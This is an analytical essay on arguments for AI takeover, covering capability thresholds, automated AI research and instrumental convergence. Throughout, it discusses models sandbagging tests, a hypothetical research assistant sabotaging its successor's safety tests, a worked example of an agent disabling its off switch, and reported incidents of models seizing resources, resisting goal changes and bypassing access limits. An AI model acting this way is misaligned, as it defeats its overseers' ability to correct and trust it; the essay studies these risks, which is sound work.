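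On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical cyber threshold. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* and released the model two days later with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was by then revising the framework itself, and that its new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%.

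### Necessary, sufficient, or part of a set

An ability is necessary for a harm if no system could cause the harm without it, and sufficient if any system with it could cause the harm. Hacking is neither necessary nor sufficient for takeover. It isn't necessary because a system might instead earn money and hardware or persuade people to hand them over. Hacking still matters because adding it to a system's other abilities can make them sufficient together.

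Some of the capabilities on Bostrom's list can substitute for one another. Hacking and economic productivity can both supply money, and hacking and social manipulation can both get a system out of its developers' control. Finding that a model is bad at social manipulation therefore rules out only some routes to power. Strategising is harder to replace, because stolen money is of little use to a system that cannot work out what to do with it. A person could supply the strategy, but that person would then probably gain the power, which would make it a case of misuse.

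The APS definition has the same structure:

APS = (research or engineering or strategy or hacking or persuasion or …) and agentic planning and strategic awareness

The abilities in brackets can substitute for one another, at least to some extent, but a system must combine planning and strategic awareness with one or more of them. Carlsmith does not say how many are enough.

OpenAI's framework describes another combination, in which a model is good at cyber offence and can also carry out long sequences of actions without human direction. Such a model might get past the sandboxes and monitors around it, and OpenAI could then lose its ability to track every other risk. A model with only the cyber skills would need someone to direct the attack, and one with only the autonomy would probably stay inside its sandbox. Testing each ability separately can therefore underestimate the danger of having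 both.

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems also combines several conditions, but two of them, whether people rely on the system and what it has access to, depend on how the system is deployed rather than on its abilities. The same model could therefore cross the threshold at one company and not at another. In Sotala's extreme human example, a person with authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war with only ordinary human intelligence.

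How capable an AI must be to count as dangerous also depends on the opposition it faces. Sotala notes that the better the world's biological defences are, the more skill in biological attack it would take to pose a major risk. Carlsmith makes the same point about hacking, and expects future defenders to have AI systems of their own. Outperforming the best individual worker is much easier than outperforming a large organisation with good technology.

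A set of abilities passes Bostrom's "wise singleton sustainability threshold" if an agent with those abilities could eventually take over much of the reachable universe, assuming it was patient, internally coordinated, careful about existential risks and unopposed. According to *Superintelligence 8*, the threshold appears to be low. Human intelligence passes it, and so would some sets of skills that are strong in only a few narrow areas. If modest abilities are enough when nobody resists, then premise 4, that the systems would succeed, is mainly a claim about how well people can resist.

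Company thresholds account for changes in available tools and defences in different ways. OpenAI compares a model's help with biological weapons to the tools available in 2021, so a new model does not look harmless just because last year's model gave the same help. Its cyber thresholds refer to well-protected targets, so as protection improves, a model could meet the Critical threshold one year and fall below it later without changing. The model's biological rating would stay the same even if a new vaccine had made the weapon useless.

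Carlsmith has not heard of a good capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for risk, and doubts that one exists. Part of the reason is that a specific set of abilities is unlikely to be necessary, because a different set might have the same effect, and a fixed level of ability is unlikely to be sufficient, because stronger defences might defeat it. "Enough ability to overcome whatever opposition there is" would be both necessary and sufficient, but it defines the system by its success, which is the circularity that effect-based definitions have to avoid.

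No threshold is ideal, so anyone who sets one has to choose whether to risk including too many systems or too few. Carlsmith chooses to include too many, and warns that some APS systems might not be very threatening, even in aggregate. This choice raises the first factor in the product of probabilities for takeover and lowers the last. Among the more precise thresholds, Carlsmith prefers machines that can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers, which has the opposite effect. That threshold is close to AGI, and Carlsmith does not think AI has to reach it to be dangerous. A developer can tolerate a threshold that includes some harmless systems, because the result is unnecessary safeguards. Including them is a bigger problem for someone arguing that takeover is likely, because every harmless system that fits the definition weakens premise 4.

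### Capability and propensity

A capability is what a system can do, and a propensity is what it tends to do. Strategic awareness is a capability, so a system could understand how power would help it without seeking any. A list of capabilities is therefore not enough to support Premise 2, which concerns the motive to seek power. Shevlane and colleagues proposed testing separately for dangerous capabilities and for a model's propensity to use them harmfully.

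Some items on current lists of dangerous capabilities combine ability and propensity. OpenAI defines sandbagging, which is performing misleadingly on tests, as an "ability and propensity", and defines undermining safeguards the same way. Anthropic expects that developers can at first argue that their models are safe mainly because the models cannot carry out serious sabotage, but that as abilities grow, developers will also have to rely on monitoring, restrictions and evidence that the models lack the propensity to deceive or sabotage.

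Showing that a model will never misuse a skill is harder than showing that it has the skill. One successful break-in proves that a model can hack, but a model could behave well in every test and still misuse that skill later. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A failed capability test is reassuring only if the model was trying, which depends on its propensities. If a model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, OpenAI's answer is to find a test that overcomes this or to assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do.

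### Two profiles and four premises

Suppose one company builds a system, the intruder, that can plan and carry out an attack on almost any network, but its model of the world contains only computers, accounts and the traffic between them. Another company has a research assistant, the insider, that is no better than a good human employee at anything. The insider understands its own situation, can conceal its intentions fairly well, and does much of the work of training and testing the company's next model.

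| Premise | Intruder | Insider |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People will build it | Very likely, since Astra already has much of the hacking ability | Likely |
| 2. It has conflicting aims and a reason to seek power | Only over computers | Possible, depending on its propensities |
| 3. People will not correct it in time | Possible, if it copies itself widely | Possible, if its sabotage goes unnoticed |
| 4. It would succeed in taking power | Very unlikely alone | Very unlikely alone |

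The intruder is a harder case for premise 2 than AlphaGo. Control of one server helps it reach another, so it can have a reason to seek a limited kind of power and to hide from intrusion-detection software. But it can't represent the engineers who might disconnect the network, so it has no reason to deceive or threaten them. Strategic awareness comes in degrees, as Carlsmith says, and the intruder has a little of it in one domain.

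The insider is not an APS system, because it doesn't outperform the best humans at anything. It could still weaken the next model's safety tests or influence the aims that model acquires in training. Anthropic's threshold covers this kind of sabotage, which makes a later catastrophe more likely and may be impossible to reverse because people never notice it. The insider could then satisfy premises 2 and 3, and a more capable successor could satisfy premise 4.

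In the original argument, all four premises had to be true of the same systems. This version applies them to a sequence of systems, none of which needs all the capabilities, so it must also assume that the successor will share the insider's aims or at least act in a way that serves them. An argument about a group of systems needs a similar assumption that they will work together. If the insider could direct the intruder, the two together would have hacking, planning and strategic awareness, and might qualify as a single APS system. If they had different aims or could not communicate, adding up their abilities would exaggerate the danger.

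## Automated AI research as the central capability

The insider was dangerous mainly because of the model it helped to build. This suggests a way to replace general intelligence with one speciality, since a system that lacks an ability could build a successor that has it. The argument has four steps:

1. People build a system, or a group of systems, that can do AI research with little or no human help.
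2. It lacks some ability that it would need in order to take power or cause mass harm.
3. AI research can produce that ability.
4. Either a person or the system itself directs the research towards producing it.

Older versions of this argument treated intelligence as a single quantity. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any human could design still more intelligent machines, which raises the question of what "more intelligent" means. The four steps do not require an answer because they depend only on which research tasks a system can do.

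In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky describes a broader version, PASTA ("Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement"), which is one or more AI systems that automate the human work behind all of science and technology. Karnofsky says PASTA would be enough to make this century the most important in history, even without AGI, because the scarcity of human minds would no longer limit innovation. The definition sets no minimum speed-up. It also covers laboratory work in every science, whereas the four steps need only AI research, most of which happens on computers.

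### How narrow AI research is

AI research involves at least five kinds of work: thinking of better training methods, writing the code, running experiments and fixing the ones that crash, judging which results to believe and which directions to pursue, and dividing people and computing power among projects. A system that is good only at writing code is a tool for researchers and could not build a successor by itself.

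Automating AI research requires considerable breadth within research but almost none outside it. The system doesn't need to understand law or medicine, or be able to talk with a voter. Several systems could also share the work, and the researcher Eric Drexler expects separate services to automate it piece by piece. The ability to learn is harder to do without, because research problems are by definition unsolved. The system's world model has to connect algorithms, data and hardware, but it can leave out politics and most of human life.

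The systems that now do AI research are language models trained on text about nearly everything, so they are much broader than the argument requires. No existing system therefore demonstrates the narrow case, though this doesn't weaken the argument.

### The arithmetic of partial automation

The speed-up from partly automating a laboratory depends on how much work is left for people. Suppose AI does a share *f* of the work instantly, people do the rest at their old speed, and every project needs the same mix of tasks as before. A project that took one year now takes 1 − *f* years, so the speed-up is at most 1/(1 − *f*).

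Most automated tasks still take some time, because someone has to check the results. If checking takes a share *c* of the time the work took before automation, the speed-up falls to 1/(1 − *f* + *cf*). The last column of the table uses *c* = 10%.

| Share of work automated | Speed-up with no checking | Speed-up with 10% checking |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 100 | 9.2 |
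| 100% | No limit | 10 |

If humans don't have to check the AI's work, automating 99% of tasks instead of 90% makes research ten times faster, so the last few tasks matter far more than the first ones. A system that could do everything except judge which experiments were worth running would still have to wait for people to decide. If humans do have to check the work, automating all the other tasks speeds research up only tenfold, unless AI also does the checking.

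The formula also assumes that the mix of tasks stays fixed. If code takes almost no effort to write, researchers can write more of it for each project, perhaps to test ten designs instead of choosing one by reasoning alone. The gain can then exceed the limit in the table, but the extra code is usually less useful than the code they would have written anyway.

### Code and research at the leading companies

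Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added eight times as much code per day to its shared codebase as they had before AI. *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (Kwa, 2026) argues that coding agents alone have therefore probably more than doubled what individual researchers achieve. If coding used to take half of their time and the mix of tasks is fixed, even instant coding could only double the number of projects, and with it the amount of code. An eightfold rise means that coding used to take at least seven-eighths of their time, or that researchers now use more code per project. A reader replied that the additional code might let a team test more product ideas while finding good ones about as often as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with these modelling assumptions.

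Research involves more than writing code, and 虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures for whole tasks lasting two to four hours. Agents completed 23% of these tasks unaided in March 2026 and 46% in October. If these figures are representative, OpenAI still needed people for more than half of such tasks in October and was well short of full automation. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also contributed to insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training.

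The most thorough outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They estimated that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check that guess.

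A doubled pace would mean that AI was speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasoning:

- Capabilities grow because developers use more computing power and because they find better methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.
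- Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, labour must rise by the square of the desired speed-up, or about 4 to 9 times.
- Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so sustaining the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps 10 times the original amount.

Anthropic's staff informally report a similar speed-up, of about 12 times. But METR (2026), in reviewing the company's February risk report, criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample and framing, and noted that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. If the true speed-up is 10 times and the mix of tasks is fixed, the formula implies that AI has taken over at least 90% of what the researchers used to do.

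*nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers a rival explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trains by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic benefited from the same method later. Epoch AI, a research group, also found that three of four capability measures accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models. This would explain the sudden change without any contribution from automated research, although it doesn't rule one out.

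### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI. Whether this threshold has been met has become a serious question within a year. In its February 2026 risk report, the company argued that the danger from automated research was very low. METR agreed but thought the evidence was inadequate, partly because the argument did not address the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

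By August, Anthropic was saying publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk but had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In November, Anthropic wrote in its share-sale prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the company already has.

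### The pretraining-loss record

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's record of how well its models do this, as a possible yardstick for shared safety limits. The measure is log-perplexity, which Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. It is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. Lower values mean better predictions.

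overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Converted back into probabilities, the geometric mean that the models gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

The record covers 13 models and uses code from OpenAI's codebase that the company had held out for testing. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to it for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

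The calculation measures how fast OpenAI's models improved but cannot show how much of the improvement came from AI doing research. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. OpenAI's president had similarly described the model released around the time of the break. If so, the steep line reflects a period of catching up and should flatten again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that it has little test data.

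Loss also doesn't translate directly into abilities. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. The trend in loss can also change without a matching change in capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a break in the loss trend that does not appear in two broader capability indices. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

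There is strong evidence that AI now does a large share of the work at these companies, but weaker evidence that it has doubled the pace of progress, since that claim relies on one company's index and on reasons that METR may not publish.

### Testing and checking as bottlenecks

If AI speeds up only some stages of research, the others may limit overall progress. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, looked for such bottlenecks across the sciences, using 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, an inventory of over 2,600 specialised AI models and a survey of 637 researchers in the US and UK. Survey respondents said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. In a 40-hour week, that means working about 1.2 times as fast.

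They put most of the time back into research, but delays moved to physical experiments and checking. They reported a bigger backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial time spent verifying AI output. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found a similar concentration among 1,819 academic users of ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages, and after about a third of requests, scientists followed up to clarify, check or revise the output.

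This is a serious problem for PASTA, which would have to automate laboratory work as well. Cell cultures don't grow faster when there are more hypotheses to test. It matters less for AI research, where most experiments are programs that AI can start, monitor and analyse. The scarce resource there is computing power, which Cotra's estimate already takes into account. This is one reason why, in that estimate, doubling progress takes about ten times the labour. Better methods can also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, and better judgement can reduce the amount wasted on bad ideas.

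However, Cotra's model assumes that labour can partly substitute for experiments. If every advance needed a fixed amount of computing power, faster researchers would soon be waiting for it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. Even if no bottleneck exists today, one could appear once research is faster, as the arithmetic of the last few tasks suggests.

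Forecasts therefore vary widely. METR's *Notes*, a page of rough research updates, includes a simple model from February 2026, also by Kwa, in which AI automates 99% of AI research in about 2032. Mowshowitz reports that Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data in November and found near-full automation plausible by the end of 2027. Progress would then keep accelerating only if each improvement added research capacity faster than the next one became harder to find.

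Step 3 is less secure than it looks, because the missing ability may be slow to test. A developer can train a model to hack by letting it attack copies of real software, because a computer can tell within seconds whether an attack worked. Persuasion is slower to test, since people have to respond. A plan for gaining political power might take years to succeed or fail, and simulations help only as far as they resemble real politics. Automated research would therefore probably produce hacking skill sooner than skill at political strategy, unless better general training improves strategic skill without specific practice.

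### What automated research adds to the argument

The four steps do not require runaway acceleration. Human researchers already build systems with new abilities, and if a bottleneck limited the speed-up to a factor of two, progress would still be faster than before. Automation speeds up research and reduces human involvement. Both effects support premise 3, that people will not correct a fault in time, because developers would have fewer months between generations and would understand less of the work behind each one.

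Premise 1 becomes much easier to defend because it requires only systems that can do AI research, which developers are deliberately building. Premise 4, that the systems would succeed in taking power, gains indirect support because the first system's successors may well be broadly capable and could have the abilities it lacked.

Premise 2, on conflicting aims and a reason to seek power, gets no such support. A system could run thousands of experiments to lower a model's loss without wanting anything outside the data centre. Its developers might choose to build persuasive or strategic successors because customers would pay for them, which would satisfy step 4 even if the system had no motive. If the system did have its own aims but could not reliably pass them on to a successor, it would have a reason not to build one. In deliberate misuse, people already have the motive and automated research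 could provide the abilities they lack, but an argument about AI takeover still has to explain why the systems would want power.

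## Whether a motive to seek power needs general intelligence or only long-term planning

The usual explanation of why AI systems would want power, as premise 2 requires, is instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro put the idea forward in 2008, and Bostrom developed it in 2012. Both expected agents to seek survival, resources and self-improvement, and to protect their goals from change. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats many, if not all, of these aims as forms of power.

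For a system to seek a particular kind of power for this reason, five things have to be true:

- It chooses actions by predicting their results and comparing the results with an objective.
- Its model of the world represents the power in question, such as a supply of money or its own continued operation.
- The power would help with the objective within the period over which the system plans.
- The system knows of a way to get the power at an acceptable cost.
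- Nothing else that the system values outweighs the gain.

To have a motive to seek power, a system must be able to plan far enough ahead and have a model of the relevant part of the world, but it does not need broad capabilities.

### Three planners

A chess engine models only the board, so searching a thousand moves deeper would not lead it to try to stop someone from unplugging the computer.

A program that schedules one company's deliveries using a model of its trucks, depots, drivers and orders may seek a little power within the company. Spare trucks help with almost any delivery target, so the program might reserve more than it needs and leave another department without enough. But it has no reason to keep itself running, because its model does not include the computer it runs on.

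An extended dispatcher has the same job and objective, but its model also includes its server, the operators who can switch it off, and a way to disable the switch. Suppose there is a 2% chance each morning that the operators switch the dispatcher off for good. Disabling the switch always works but takes the whole first day. Over a plan of *H* days, the dispatcher makes deliveries on an average of 0.98 + 0.98² + … + 0.98^*H* days if it leaves the switch alone, and 0.98 × (*H* − 1) days if it disables the switch.

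| Length of plan | Switch left alone | Switch disabled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 4.71 | 3.92 |
| 10 days | 8.96 | 8.82 |
| 11 days | 9.76 | 9.80 |
| 30 days | 22.3 | 28.4 |

The extended dispatcher therefore has a reason to disable the switch if it plans at least 11 days ahead, although it still does only one job. Teaching the ordinary dispatcher to write poetry and diagnose illnesses would make it much more general but wouldn't give it that reason. The planning horizon also matters less when power takes little time or effort to gain. If disabling the switch took no time, even a dispatcher that planned only two days ahead would have a reason to do it.

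An AI dispatcher could have a reason to avoid shutdown without having a reason to take over a country. To have a reason for a takeover, it would need a model of the world that represents how laws, officials and public opinion affect deliveries. That is close to a connected world model and to Carlsmith's strategic awareness. Seeking more power requires a model that connects more of the world. The ability to learn isn't strictly necessary, but it could broaden a narrow model. For example, a dispatcher that could learn from the company's logs might discover that operators had switched off earlier versions.

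### What long-term planning requires a system to know

The distinction between horizon and scope would matter little if long-term planning always came with a wide model of the world. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem that partly supports this idea. The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, where each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and can eventually get from any state to any other.

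The agent receives a goal, which is either a sequence of sub-goals (such as reaching the depot, loading, and then reaching the customer) or a choice between several such sequences. The goal's depth *n* is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate *d* if its chance of achieving each goal of depth *n* or less is at least (1 − *d*) times the best possible chance.

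Let *P* be the true probability that a given action in one state leads to another particular state. Richens and colleagues show that anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can calculate an estimate of *P* whose error is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *d*)) )

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose the agent can press button A and then aim for at most *k* failures in its next ten delivery attempts, or press button B and aim for more than *k*. A competent agent presses the button for the likelier outcome. If 30% of attempts fail on average, it presses B when *k* is 2 and A when *k* is 3. An observer can infer from that switch that the failure rate is roughly 30%. Deeper goals allow more attempts, which makes the estimate more precise.

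For *P* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.25 at a depth of *n* = 10 and 0.075 at *n* = 100. Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent (*d* = 0.9) must still encode probabilities to within 0.075 if it does so at a depth of 900.

Purely short-sighted agents, which only have to achieve goals with their next action, need no such model. The same choices can be optimal whatever the probabilities are, so the probabilities can't be inferred from those choices.

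The word "general" in the paper's title means competence at many goals within one environment, which may be tiny. The experiments used one with 20 states and five actions, and the method recovered a fairly accurate model even though the agent failed completely at some goals. The proof uses only *n* either-or goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random or see only part of their environment, and also obtains a model from agents that can handle a narrower class of goals. A narrow system that plans far ahead can therefore meet the theorem's conditions.

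But the model covers only the environment in which the agent is competent. If the dispatcher schedules deliveries well, the theorem implies that it has a model of the company, but not that it has a model of the dispatcher's operators. The theorem doesn't cover permanent shutdown, because an agent cannot leave that state. Even for a temporary shutdown with a 2% daily chance, the error bound at *n* = 100 and *d* = 0.1 is 0.021, which is larger than the chance itself, so an agent this competent could treat the risk as zero. Richens and colleagues also stress that they prove the agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

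Long-term planning therefore doesn't guarantee the kind of model that premise 2 requires. An agent is more likely to develop that model through the work people assign it. An agent that has to keep a project going for months will do better if it can predict when people will interrupt it, so developers who train agents on such projects will reward that knowledge. Language models also learn about operators and off switches from ordinary text, whatever tasks they are used for.

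### When useful power is worth pursuing

In Bostrom's version of instrumental convergence, certain things would help with a wide range of goals, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, denies that the second claim follows from the first. Someone may have many uses for money and still not rob a bank, because they also value fairness and other people's welfare. In the 30-day example, disabling the switch is worth about six days of deliveries. If the extended dispatcher also counts interfering with its operators as a loss equal to seven days of deliveries, it will leave the switch alone.

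Thorstad adds that a takeover argument requires a stronger claim, which he calls catastrophic goal pursuit. A wide range of agents would have to seek so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity. To do that, an agent would have to give human disempowerment far too little weight, or care about something else enough to outweigh it. A slightly misaligned agent, such as one that cares a little too much about people drinking green tea, would not seek that much power.

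Gallow notes in *Instrumental Convergence?* that being a billionaire would help most people with their aims, but few try to become one because the attempt takes years and usually fails. One common reply is that acquiring power would have few drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires. That is only partly right, because some drawbacks also depend on ability. The extended dispatcher loses deliveries during the day it spends on the switch, and it would lose fewer if it were better at disabling switches, whatever else it values. Greater ability can therefore strengthen a system's motive to seek power without changing its goals.

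Real systems may not value the right things enough to hold back, and there are many small examples of training that went wrong. Developers rewarded one agent for having few visibly dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, and that language models understand human values much better. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons.

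A model's answer to a question is weak evidence of how it will act during a task. In September 2026, Anthropic reported on incidents in which its models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. When researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions.

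### Counting goals

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues used mathematics to try to settle what most agents would do. They considered every way of rearranging an agent's rewards among the states it could reach. Suppose an agent can shut down, which leaves it in one state forever, or stay on and choose one of three other final states. If the four states have four different rewards, shutdown has the highest reward in a quarter of the arrangements, so an optimal agent stays on in the other three-quarters.

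The general theorem compares two actions that lead to separate parts of the environment. If one part contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do in the other, then moving to the part with more options is optimal for at least as many arrangements of the rewards. Turner and colleagues also give a measure of the power an agent has in state *s*:

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

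Here V* is the total reward an optimal agent would collect from *s* onwards, R(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, and E is the average over the rewards the agent might have. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that when γ is close to 1 optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

The theorems hold in worlds with only a few states, so they do not require an agent with broad abilities. They assume that the agent acts optimally for its rewards, and they depend heavily on how the modeler divides the world into states. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent only counts sheep and from which it cannot return. Dreamland has more options than staying on, so by the same theorem most agents would tend to go there. It seems more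 sensible to assume that an agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, but then we can also infer little from the number of states about whether an agent would avoid shutdown.

Thorstad also objects that developers do not pick rewards at random. Even if most rearrangements of a person's values would favour robbing an old lady over helping her across the street, it does not follow that the person nearly became a robber. This objection applies to AI only to the extent that training reliably produces the values developers intend, which is one of the points the two sides dispute.

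Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires are random, and still finds less convergence than Bostrom did. Such an agent would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, keep its desires unchanged and give it more choices later, but Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or resources. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to gather resources first, because that would delay the milk.

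Tarsney finds more truth in the thesis. In his model, an agent maximises its expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by probability, and nobody knows which outcomes it prefers. A situation gives the agent more power if it lets the agent choose from a wider range of probabilities for those outcomes. If situation Y offers every option that X does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose Y. If Y expands the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

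Survival usually passes the weaker test, because a surviving agent could do nothing and get roughly the same result as a dead one. This is consistent with the milk example, because Tarsney compares situations an agent could be in, while Gallow's milk carrier needs time to reach the better situation.

Most real choices give up some options to gain others, which may make it impossible to predict what a random agent would do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One choice lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the others equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one to a half and leaves the others at a sixth each. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the rest equally will prefer the first choice, while an agent that likes only one outcome will prefer the second. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power could predict both agents' choices.

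Tarsney's exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Almost every agent in the model would want this power, or something close to it, unless the agent already expected a very good outcome or would have to give up a great deal to get it. The thesis predicts much less in a world with many strong competitors, where nobody could hope for that much power.

This makes the motive depend partly on ability. A narrow planner may have no reason to attempt a takeover because it predicts that it would fail, while a system with the same goals and a good chance of success might find the attempt worthwhile. Premise 2 does not directly need broad abilities, but if the chance of success depends on them, as the defence of premise 4 may require, then the motive partly depends on them too.

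### Counting plans

In 2023 Rob Bensinger, who writes about AI risk, made an argument that doesn't depend on counting goals. He considers a plan chosen at random from all those that could be written down, with a preference for shorter ones. The only thing known about the plan is that it would achieve something superhumanly difficult, such as running fast emulations of human brains. Bensinger believes that carrying it out would almost certainly kill everyone. In this view the plans themselves are dangerous, and an AI needs no motive beyond completing its task.

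Turner replied in January 2026 that this claim is about most successful plans, whereas instrumental convergence is about most goals. "Most plans" also has no definite meaning until someone says how likely an AI is to choose each plan, and a preference for shorter plans already assumes something about those likelihoods. Turner accepts that the world determines the "alignment tax", which is how much success an AI gives up by rejecting unsafe plans, but whether the AI gives up that success depends on how it selects plans. For the extended dispatcher on a 30-day plan, the tax is about 22% of its deliveries, and a version that rules out interfering with its operators will accept that loss.

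One reader defended Bensinger by comparing plans with gas in two connected containers. Someone could in principle close the door between the containers at the right moment to trap 55% of the particles on one side, but in practice this will not happen, because so few arrangements of the particles are that uneven. If safe plans are that rare, the fact that an AI could select one may not help much. But Bensinger has not shown that they are, and training does not pick plans at random. The disagreement is about how rare safe plans are for a given task and how strongly training favours them.

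Bensinger's argument also requires a system with broad abilities. The claim that most successful plans are harmful is plausible only for extremely ambitious tasks, since most successful plans for next week's deliveries are harmless. A system that could find and carry out a plan to emulate human brains would need broad abilities, at least across science and engineering.

### How current models behave

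None of the formal results shows what a trained system will value, so they cannot replace tests of real models. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the philosophical criticisms, arguing that they change what has to be shown empirically but do not remove the safety concern.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven realistic office-computing tasks. Each task had an approved method and a shortcut, such as taking another team's cloud credits or disabling the controls that would shut down a machine. The models took such shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these cases. When the experimenters blocked the approved method, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points. Telling models that success was critical had no comparable effect.

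That pattern fits instrumental reasoning but fits poorly with a general appetite for power, since the shortcuts became more common when the task required them. *SysAdmin* (2026) tested models as administrators of a simulated Linux system and estimated that they sought power unprompted in 0 to about 5% of cases, depending on the model. Resistance to changes in their goals was a more pronounced problem.

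Similar behaviour has occurred outside controlled tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes cases where Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web access. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access in its internal evaluations.

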